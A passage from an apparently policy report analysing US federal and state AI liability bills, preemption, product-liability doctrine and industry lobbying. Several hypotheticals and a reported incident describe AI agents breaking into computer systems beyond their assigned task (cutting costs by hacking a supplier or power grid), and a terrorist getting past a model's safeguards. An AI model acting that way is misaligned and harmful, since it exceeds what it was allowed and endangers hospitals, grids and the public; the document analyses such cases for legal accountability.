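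The Illinois bill could have defeated claims under Illinois law even where families had strong proof that the developer had been careless. It might not have protected the developer everywhere, however. If some of the victims lived in Ohio, their families could have argued that Ohio law applied to their claims.

### OpenAI changes its position

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April 2026. Caitlin Niedermeyer, a member of its global affairs team, testified that the country should avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and that state laws could help by moving towards a common federal system. A company spokesperson said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

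These are reasons to have similar safety rules in every state, but they don't explain why a developer that follows the publication rules should escape liability for careless testing. In its statement in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, OpenAI also emphasised consistent rules, with penalties like those in California and New York.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer's case for combining safety standards with reduced liability would be a better defence of the shield, but it depends on standards that require enough care, and SB 3444 let the company write its own standards. Nuclear operators also have limited liability, but they must carry insurance and a strong regulator oversees them.

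Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It said that a transparency law should also hold companies accountable for reducing the most serious risks. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes two law professors who agreed that the bill required too little. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the defendant's state of mind typically doesn't matter under the law on very dangerous activities, but would have been decisive under SB 3444. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

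Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would have required published safety and child-protection plans, independent audits and incident reports. Munis reports that it would also have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Representative Daniel Didech's Illinois House bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, included similar requirements for plans and audits. Didech later became the lead House sponsor of SB 315, which keeps the audit requirement but has no liability rule for harm to children.

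OpenAI endorsed SB 3444 in April but no longer supported its central provision by the time the Senate voted on the alternative. In May, Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," according to a report by the newsletter Transformer, reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026).

Cunningham had said in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief for developers. The Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May. The next day, it sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026). BillTrack50 (2026) gives the same date for SB 3444's return and lists no date of passage. Cunningham became a co-sponsor of SB 315.

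### Certification in exchange for protection

A legislature can make a liability shield depend on an outside check, so that a developer can't qualify merely by publishing its own plan. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, originally took this approach. The state would have approved private organisations to certify AI systems, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage.

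How much a certificate protects a developer depends on its legal effect. Suppose the developer in the pathogen case had one, but the families could prove that it had tested carelessly. If the certificate were a complete defence, the families would lose. If it only created a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, they could still win with that evidence. The presumption would change less than it seems to, because plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness. It might mainly make juries reluctant to second-guess an official-looking approval.

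An insurer loses money if it approves a dangerous model, while a certifier usually loses only its reputation. If developers can choose among competing certifiers, the most lenient one may attract the most business. The state can reduce this problem by withdrawing approval from careless certifiers, but officials would need to know enough about the models to recognise carelessness. Newsom signed an amended SB 813 in September 2026, so the original design is not a guide to the law California adopted.

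Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal bill from June 2025, would instead have protected AI developers from liability in return for disclosure, in a narrower set of cases. It covered AI that licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, use when serving clients. A developer would have had to publish documents explaining the system's capabilities, limits and instructions, and keep them up to date. A developer that behaved recklessly or committed fraud would have lost the protection.

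The RISE Act would not have protected the developer from the families' claims, because the terrorist isn't a professional serving a client. If an engineer had relied on a model's faulty advice and blacked out a region, the bill might have shielded the developer and left the engineer and her employer liable. That makes some sense if the engineer could have recognised the error, since the bill would have given her the information to judge the tool, but less if neither the model's documents nor her training could have revealed the flaw.

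### How federal law can displace a tort claim

The RISE Act would have limited claims under state law, which Congress can do because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, including tort law. The savings clauses in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 can't stop Congress from limiting tort claims, because they only keep those state laws from displacing such claims.

Small differences in the wording of a federal statute can decide whether a state tort claim survives. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued after a boat's propeller killed his wife. A federal statute barred any conflicting state "law or regulation" on boat safety, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that this phrase didn't bar his tort claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a catheter burst during his heart procedure. Federal officials had approved the device, and another federal statute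 barred states from adding a different "requirement". The Court held that "requirement" included duties under tort law, so the patient's claims failed.

A federal savings clause helps preserve common-law claims, but it doesn't protect all of them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her 1987 car had no airbag. The federal statute said that obeying its safety standards did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Court still rejected her claim, because the regulation had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. An AI developer sued for not using a particular safeguard could make a similar argument if a federal agency had deliberately allowed several kinds.

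Federal officials have tried several ways to limit state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal state tort law by itself. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which would require legislation.

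When Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 that July, he said Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass a similar law, according to the Daily Herald. By then, members of both chambers were working on federal rules.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have displaced for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on the use or deployment of models. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

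Ordinary negligence claims would probably have survived this wording, because negligence law applies to everyone and doesn't specifically regulate AI. A state statute like the ARCH Act would have been more vulnerable because it applies only to frontier developers. But those developers could owe damages for releasing a model as well as for building it, so a court would have had to decide whether such a statute regulated development or deployment. The draft could therefore have preserved existing tort law while making it harder for states to adopt strict liability.

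On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which had a narrower preemption clause. According to Broadband Breakfast, section 9(b) would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

The families' negligence claim doesn't fit easily into any of those categories, and the duty to take reasonable care isn't new. A law that made developers pay for catastrophic harm would also probably have survived, since paying damages is different from publishing a report or hiring an auditor. A claim that the developer was negligent only because it had not hired an outside auditor would be a harder case, because the company could argue that a verdict against it would impose a new audit requirement. The families would do better to name a missing safeguard that would have blocked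 the terrorist.

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that changed the clause to "floor preemption", which lets states require more than federal law does. If Congress required an audit every year, for instance, a state could require one every six months. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had criticised the June draft for imposing a ceiling, which would have barred states from exceeding federal requirements.

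The change makes tort claims more likely to survive, because a rule that makes developers pay for additional harm normally gives the public more protection. But Congress could set a federal floor that lets states adopt stricter audit rules and still provide, in another section, that a developer that passes a federal audit can't be sued for negligence. Trahan had not released the full text by late November, so it isn't clear from the outline whether every tort claim would survive. The bill would have to be reintroduced if it didn't pass before the next Congress began in January 2027.

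### The Senate's duty-of-care draft

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks over a bill among Senate Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would override state AI laws and require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The negotiators had published no text by 14 September.

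A federal duty of care might not give victims a right to sue, because Congress could leave enforcement entirely to officials. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), federal courts have generally refused to let private parties sue under a federal statute unless Congress meant to create that right. If the law creating the duty preserved state negligence claims, plaintiffs could still sue under state law and cite a breach of the federal duty as evidence of the developer's negligence, which would give them a stronger case than they have now.

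The families would be worse off if the bill displaced state tort law and gave them no federal claim. The phrase "state AI laws" doesn't clearly include negligence law, which applies to car drivers and hospitals as well as AI developers. But if the final text barred additional state "requirements", a court might read that word to include tort duties, as the Supreme Court did in *Riegel*. The developer could argue that because the government had reviewed its model and allowed the release, a jury could not demand stronger safeguards. The families would reply that failing to block a model isn't the same as approving its design. To keep their claims out of that dispute, Congress would have to state that developers remain liable under state tort law even if the government allows the release.

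## Product liability and hacking bills, and what courts are doing meanwhile

While Senate negotiators discussed a federal duty of care, other lawmakers proposed new grounds for suing AI developers. Most of their bills would treat AI systems as products, making developers liable for defective models as carmakers are for faulty brakes. One would extend the federal law against hacking to companies whose AI agents break into computers. A few state bills go further and would make developers liable no matter how careful they had been.

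### What makes a product defective

American courts recognise three kinds of product defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its maker's design, like a bottle with a cracked neck. It has a design defect if the design itself is too dangerous. It has a warning defect if the maker left out instructions or warnings that would have made it reasonably safe.

Only the rule on manufacturing defects is fully strict. A bottler is liable for harm caused by a cracked bottle even if it inspected every bottle. That rule rarely fits AI, because every copy of a model is normally identical to the version its developer chose to release. A plaintiff could argue that a model whose outputs violate its developer's written rules departs from its intended design. The developer could answer that the released model is exactly what training produced.

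For design defects, many states require the plaintiff to prove a reasonable alternative design, a safer version that the maker could have sold without making the product too much less useful. The American Law Institute adopted this test in its 1998 Restatement on product liability. Other states look at whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. California accepts either approach. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), its courts have also required the manufacturer to prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury.

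The duty to warn covers risks the maker knew or should have known about. Warnings help users who want to avoid the danger, so they do little to stop a terrorist who is looking for it.

### The same attack under two rules

Suppose the developer in the pathogen case had tested its model carefully, but the terrorist got past the safeguards with a trick nobody had discovered. The families sue over the model's design. The best alternative design they can find is a model trained without papers on dangerous viruses.

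Suppose also that releasing the model carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an attack. The 300 deaths are a $3 billion loss, so the expected harm was $3 million. Leaving out the papers would have halved the chance and reduced the expected harm by $1.5 million, but it would have made the model worth $5 million less to vaccine researchers. A court would probably find that leaving them out was not a reasonable alternative, and the families would receive nothing.

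If the legislature had declared frontier development abnormally dangerous, the families would not have to show an alternative design. Once they proved that the model caused the deaths, the developer would owe $3 billion, or as much of that as it could pay. Treating a model as a product makes the developer pay only for risks that a better design would have removed at a reasonable price. The public bears the other $3 million of expected harm in this example.

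Product liability also normally begins when a company sells or distributes something. If the developer had never released the model, the owners of the machines damaged by the escaped worm might have no product claim, though they could still sue for negligence. The Future of Life Institute (2026) wrote the ARCH Act to cover "the development, training, and release" of a frontier model, so the Act's rule doesn't depend on a sale.

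Even if the model was defective, the developer could argue that the terrorist's crime broke the chain of causation. Mackenzie Arnold, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), warned the Senate that courts may accept this argument and leave victims with a claim only against "small, hostile actors with limited funds". He recommended strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure. LawAI has asked Congress to apply the same rule to harm from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, because courts can rule only on the facts before them and may respond slowly.

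Product liability has an advantage over the ARCH Act for smaller accidents. A single death is enough for a claim, even if the developer has not trained a frontier model.

### Three federal proposals

| | AI LEAD Act | Blackburn's draft | AI Agent Accountability Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of fault | Negligence for design and warnings, strict liability for a defective condition | Negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty | Recklessness for operators, missing reasonable safeguards for developers |
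| Who may sue | Individuals, groups of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general | Injured claimants, with officials enforcing other parts | Federal and state attorneys general for court orders; victims perhaps under existing hacking law |
| Money | Uncapped compensation and lawyers' fees, plus penalties in federal suits | Compensation for similar harms, plus fines under other parts | Civil liability and criminal penalties |
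| Status | In committee since 29 September 2025 | Discussion draft of 18 March 2026 | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act is the most developed of the three. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it as S. 2937. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the senators drew partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, an association of mostly conservative state legislators.

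Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a claimant could win by proving any of the following:

- The developer designed the system carelessly. She would normally have to prove a reasonable alternative design.
- The developer carelessly failed to warn of a risk that it knew about or should have foreseen.
- The system broke an express promise that the developer had made about it.
- The system was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when the developer sold or distributed it.

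The last ground is strict liability, under which the developer would owe damages even if it had "exercised all possible care", including for reasonably foreseeable misuse. The terrorist's misuse was easy to foresee, so the hard part for the families would be showing that the model was defective. The bill doesn't define "defective", and it applies the alternative-design test to careless design but not to this ground. A court could hold that a model is defective if a terrorist can get past its safeguards, even if nobody knew how to build better ones. It could also borrow the alternative-design test, in which case the families would lose again. The bill's effect on catastrophic risk depends largely on which reading courts choose.

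Other provisions would help victims more clearly. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", they would not need to prove an alternative design. This would matter if a developer released, without safeguards, a model that could design pathogens. A system that broke an official safety rule would count as defective for the risks the rule addressed, but a developer that obeyed the rule could still be held liable. The definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not claim that a dangerous ability fell outside the design just because it was unexpected.

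The bill would also cover financial losses. In Ramakrishnan's example, a consumer defrauded by a carelessly built sales agent has no negligence claim, but that consumer could sue under the bill.

Companies would have a harder time suing. The bill defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation, and its headings refer to harm to businesses. But the section that creates the right to sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that Congress had left companies out by mistake. Even then, if the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems ran on a model that OpenAI had not yet sold or distributed, its claims over design and defective condition would probably fail.

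The bill partly addresses developers that cannot pay. If the developer is insolvent, the claimant could collect from the deployer, meaning anyone who uses or operates the system, to the same extent as from the developer. In the pathogen case the terrorist himself is a deployer, so this would help the families only if a richer company had operated the model for him. The rule could also be very harsh, because a clinic whose AI supplier went bankrupt might owe everything the supplier would have owed for an accident the clinic could not have prevented. The bill doesn't require insurance or mention punitive damages.

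Two further criticisms published on Mondaq are that a defect "at the time of sale" may be hard to identify if the system keeps learning afterwards, and that the bill's retroactive reach may be unfair. The bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier conduct. That could compensate people already harmed, but it can't make developers more careful about models they have already released.

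BillTrack50 lists five sponsors and no action since the bill went to the Judiciary Committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee names the Social Media Victims Law Center among the bill's supporters. The bill's findings cite teenagers who died after using chatbots but don't mention pandemics or power grids.

### Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a nearly 300-page discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act. Its liability rules, as described in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (Stone, 2026), closely resemble those of the AI LEAD Act. The draft uses the same exception for manifestly unreasonable designs, covers nearly the same kinds of harm, and would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it.

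For catastrophic risk, the more important part may be a fine that doesn't depend on an accident. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part in federal evaluations or pay at least $1 million a day. That fine would matter even to a company that could never pay for a catastrophe. However, it would only make the company submit to testing, not pay for any danger the tests revealed.

The draft would also repeal Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. The repeal would take effect two years after the draft became law. Blackburn combined these provisions with rules on copyright, children's safety, data centres and political bias in AI. She had not formally introduced the draft by 24 March.

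### Hacking by AI agents

The AI Agent Accountability Act followed the Hugging Face intrusion. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley discussed the break-in at a hearing on 30 September. Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same product liability standards as other manufacturers. He summed this up as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

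That describes strict liability, which Hawley's bill would not impose. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to MeriTalk, someone who knowingly runs an AI agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, and failed to add reasonable safeguards. Hawley announced the bill with Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, and *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that they had introduced it.

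Suppose a company tells an AI agent to find ways to cut its software costs, and the agent breaks into a supplier's network and crashes the computer systems of a hospital's emergency department. The hospital could easily show that a frontier developer had reason to know about the agent's hacking ability, because these developers test for it and publish the results. The dispute would be about whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable, which is much the same question as in a negligence case. If the developer had used every safeguard known to work, it would owe nothing under the bill.

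The hospital might also have trouble suing. Existing hacking law lets victims seek compensation but bars suits over the negligent design of software. Unless the bill changes that provision, a developer could argue that missing safeguards are negligent design and that the hospital's suit is therefore barred. Attorneys general could still ask a court to stop the conduct.

The criminal penalties could deter executives where damages do not, because the threat of prison remains even if the company is bankrupt. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". Prosecutors would still have to prove fault beyond reasonable doubt, and the bill would not cover harm that involved no hacking, such as harm from a pathogen.

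Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at the September hearing, thought hacking law was a poor fit because it often requires proof of intent, a standard Congress wrote for human criminals. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he suggested that state tort law could already hold developers accountable and urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

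### October's drafts and the new Congress

On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, who also helped write the FRONTIER Act, released a draft liability bill called the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Third parties are the right people to help if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, since most victims of a pandemic or a blackout would never have used the model. How much the draft would help them depends on what they must prove. If they still had to show carelessness, victims' families would lose whenever a terrorist used a trick that no careful developer could have found.

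The same day, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework for frontier AI. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) covers both proposals, but Cantwell's relies on rules and inspections. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write safety standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before release. The six areas listed in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* do not include a right for victims to sue.

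Cantwell's standards could still strengthen lawsuits. Under the AI LEAD Act, a model that violated an applicable safety regulation would count as defective, so the families could win by showing that the developer had left out a required safeguard against biological misuse. That would work only if the standards were binding, and NIST usually writes voluntary guidance, which is partly why the libertarian Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomes the agency's role. A developer that ignored voluntary guidance might look careless to a jury, but its model would not automatically be defective.

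Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's elections and will take control in January 2027. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says that they plan to require independent testing of advanced AI and strengthen consumer protection, and may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm. The report named no bill, and clarifying responsibility could mean anything from adopting strict liability to codifying existing negligence law. If the current Congress doesn't pass the AI LEAD Act, its sponsors will have to start again in the next one, like those of the FRONTIER Act. President Trump could also veto any bill that passes. In September he said that officials already had adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to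 commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), this suggested that he would not sign new AI rules.

### Rhode Island's strict liability bills

Some state legislators have proposed dropping the fault requirement. In early 2025, Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson of Rhode Island sponsored S 358 and H 5224. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) presents the two bills as the same legislation and includes Weil's endorsement of it as "balanced" and "innovation-friendly".

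The House text, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), would have made developers of large models strictly liable, "regardless of the degree of care they exercised". It used SB 1047's thresholds for computing power and cost. The victim had to be someone who was not using the model, and had to show that the model did something that would be negligent, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult had done it. The victim also had to show that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model could have intended or reasonably anticipated that conduct.

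The bill therefore judged the model's conduct instead of the developer's. Suppose a factory owner asks an agent to cut his electricity costs, and it hacks the grid's control system and blacks out a region. A person who did that would have committed a crime, and the owner had no reason to expect it, so the developer would pay for the resulting injuries even if the developer had tested the agent for a year. For crimes that require a guilty mind, the court would presume that the agent had the same intention as a person who acted that way.

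In the pathogen case, by contrast, the developer would not be strictly liable because the terrorist intended the attack, so the families would have to rely on negligence. This exclusion makes the bill much narrower than the ARCH Act, but it avoids making a developer pay for every crime committed with its model.

One problem with the condition about what users could anticipate is that the developer's strict liability would shrink as evidence of the danger grew. As more agents break into computers and the incidents become well known, more users could reasonably anticipate that their own agents might do the same.

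The bill also gave developers two defences. They would owe nothing if the model had met the standard of care for a person doing the same job, or if it had only performed worse than the user expected, without doing anything that would be wrongful in a person. These defences fit an AI driver or bookkeeper better than an agent with abilities no human has, since there is no established standard of care for someone who can search a million computers for flaws in an afternoon.

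BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) records that a Senate committee held S 358 for further study on 18 March 2025, and that the bill died on 20 June.

Carson introduced a revised version, H 8052, in February 2026. The bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), drops the size thresholds and the restriction to people who were not using the model. It also partly fixes the problem of anticipation, because the developer would escape liability only if the user or a company that modified the system had intended the conduct or caused it through negligence.

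However, H 8052, which would impose strict liability for some accidents, also makes the two defences absolute, so they would defeat claims under existing law too. Suppose the terrorist had posed as a vaccine researcher so convincingly that a careful human virologist would have helped him. The model would have met the human standard of care, and the developer could defeat even an ordinary negligence claim despite having skipped every test for biological misuse. The defences also still refer to a "covered model", which the revised bill no longer defines, so a court would first have to decide what they apply to.

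The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) opposed H 8052, arguing that developers have "little to no visibility or control" over how others use their models. This objection is reasonable for a small developer whose model is built into another company's product, but weaker for a frontier developer that runs the model on its own servers and can monitor how people use it.

The New York State Legislature's *A. 8833* would make developers of covered models strictly liable, in nearly the same words as Rhode Island's 2025 text. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) lists the bill as in committee in January 2026.

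### Chatbots as products

New Jersey's A5607 covers a different group of victims. Legislators introduced it on 5 October 2026, and it passed one Assembly committee two weeks later and went to another. It would classify chatbots as products and make their providers liable for "any injury to a user from the use of its chatbot", according to the text quoted in Landes's *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*. Providers could not avoid liability by showing that they took reasonable care.

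Read literally, the rule is stricter than ordinary product liability because the user would not have to prove a defect. A court might still require that proof, since the bill places the rule within New Jersey's product liability law. But the rule protects only users. Someone poisoned by advice she requested from a chatbot could sue under the bill, but the families of the 300 pathogen victims could not. The bill's $5,000 per violation applies to official penalties and users' privacy claims, so it would give developers almost no additional reason to prevent a catastrophe.

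Illinois legislators considered a nearly identical liability rule in HB5044, the *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). The House sent it back to the Rules Committee on 27 March (Illinois General Assembly, *HB5044*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which supports the New Jersey bill, has published a template for such laws.

In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois HB5044, the Chatbot Liability Act* (2026), NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, called treating AI systems as products the bill's "core error" and argued that existing fraud and negligence laws already hold bad actors accountable. Those laws cover careless developers, but they don't help the people the bill is meant to compensate, who are injured by a chatbot even though its provider took reasonable care.

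### The Future of Life Institute's product bill

The product bill that the Future of Life Institute published alongside the ARCH Act fits frontier models better than the chatbot bills do. It would treat a model's developer as its manufacturer, and would let victims of a defective model collect the full damages from any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. The developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model, unless it should have expected the change when it released the model. A company that published its model's weights could therefore not avoid liability because a stranger had removed the safeguards, if that was easy to foresee.

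States would keep their existing tests for defects, but the bill would direct courts applying them to consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time, whether the developer had guarded against misuse and theft, and whether it had tested the model rigorously and independently before release. A shutdown button would not protect a developer from liability if the model acted too fast for anyone to press it. Following the state of the art would not be a complete defence either if the developer had fallen short of the practices in the bill.

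The bill is also stronger on evidence than the ARCH Act. Developers would have to keep test results, incident reports and logs of their models' behaviour for at least six years after release. If relevant records were missing, the court could infer that they would have hurt the developer's case, which would make it riskier to destroy or withhold records. Courts would also examine the quality of the testing, so developers would have less to gain by not looking for dangers.

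But the families would still need to prove a defect. If the developer had done everything the bill describes and the terrorist found a new trick anyway, the families would probably lose. The institute's two bills cover each other's gaps fairly well, since product liability would apply to accidents below the ARCH Act's thresholds and the ARCH Act would apply to catastrophes where no defect can be proved.

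### What *Garcia* decided

Courts have begun to treat AI as a product without waiting for these bills. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company for product liability and negligence, among other claims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in the conversations.

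The distinction goes back at least to *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people relied on a reference book to pick wild mushrooms and needed liver transplants after eating them. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. A developer sued over a pathogen would cite that case and argue that its model had supplied only information. The families would do better to follow *Garcia* and base their claims on missing features, such as a system that detects and blocks users who are assembling a weapon.

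The judge in *Garcia* also allowed a claim against Google, as the alleged maker of a component of the app, to proceed. The ruling matters to frontier developers because their models often reach the public inside other companies' products.

But the ruling came before trial, when a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true. It also does not bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. Other defendants can still argue that AI is a service, not a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) lists the distinction between products and services among the arguments that have helped defendants get cases dismissed.

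Plaintiffs have since brought similar claims against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued in August 2025. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) cites more suits from November 2025 that blame ChatGPT for users' delusions and suicides.

These cases could settle questions that would arise after a catastrophe, such as whether a general-purpose model is a product, which safeguards count as reasonable alternative designs, and how a plaintiff can prove that a conversation caused what someone did next. A ruling that OpenAI should have ended a dangerous conversation, for example, would help the families argue that a developer should have cut off the terrorist. The courts may also obtain evidence about how developers test their models and why they release them.

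The chatbot cases are less useful for the hardest parts of the pathogen case. The people who died were using the product themselves. Product liability generally protects bystanders too, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes, but these cases don't address whether a developer must pay bystanders for a user's deliberate crime. They also don't involve an unreleased model that escapes from a test. A large developer could also afford the damages at stake, so even a victory for every plaintiff would not solve the judgment-proof problem.

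## Why the proposals found few legislative sponsors

By late 2026, product liability for AI had sponsors from both parties in the U.S. Senate, and strict liability had reached a few state bills. Mandatory insurance for frontier developers had almost no legislative support, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks had no known sponsor. Three American states had passed disclosure laws covering the same catastrophic risks. A good explanation has to account for these differences in support.

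### Industry opposition and money

The history of outside audits fits the view that the companies' opposition is the main obstacle. New York's original RAISE bill required audits, but lawmakers removed the requirement after the industry objected, according to a Transformer report that Miller reproduces. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a bill with audits, and the House passed it unanimously. Weil also told Filan in 2024 that many of the state legislators he was talking to were afraid of doing anything that "runs afoul of the tech lobby".

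That lobby is large. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Issue One (2026), which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that 11 large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six of the companies, about one for every two members of Congress. From July to September, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each.

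Little of this spending clearly concerned liability. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists children's safety, chip exports, electricity costs and cybersecurity tests among the subjects that Anthropic and OpenAI raised, but not liability. A lobbyist quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), though, described AI as partly "a liability question", like social media. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a lobbying report doesn't show which side a company took on a provision, or whether it succeeded.

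The companies' executives and investors spent much more on elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts), wants one federal rulebook for AI instead of differing state laws. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts its funds at $125 million. The news site NOTUS reports that four people supplied $50 million of the $50.3 million in one of the network's filings: OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival group, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, to support candidates who want more oversight of AI. Meta has funded its own super PACs to influence AI policy in Texas and California, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

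By 20 October, Leading the Future had spent about $34 million on congressional races and groups that favour stronger safeguards had spent about $39 million, according to CNBC figures cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million to keep him out of Congress, and a committee that Anthropic supports spent about $15 million to help him. He lost his primary by 35% to 39%.

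But the RAISE Act gave victims no new right to sue. The two networks mainly disagreed about whether federal law should displace state AI laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Their spending could still have discouraged liability bills. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI regulation altogether. Any such effect is hard to prove, because a legislator who never files a bill leaves no record of why. The threat may also have weakened in November, when most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

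The companies also disagree with one another about liability. Anthropic fought the Illinois liability shield. OpenAI, which had supported the bill, later said that it had been "silent" on the shield and that some people had mistaken this for support. The industry had enough influence to remove audits in New York, but OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill didn't get the shield passed. Anthropic's opposition to the shield is weak evidence of how it would respond to strict liability, because in its 2024 letter on SB 1047 it accepted liability only for developers whose precautions fell short.

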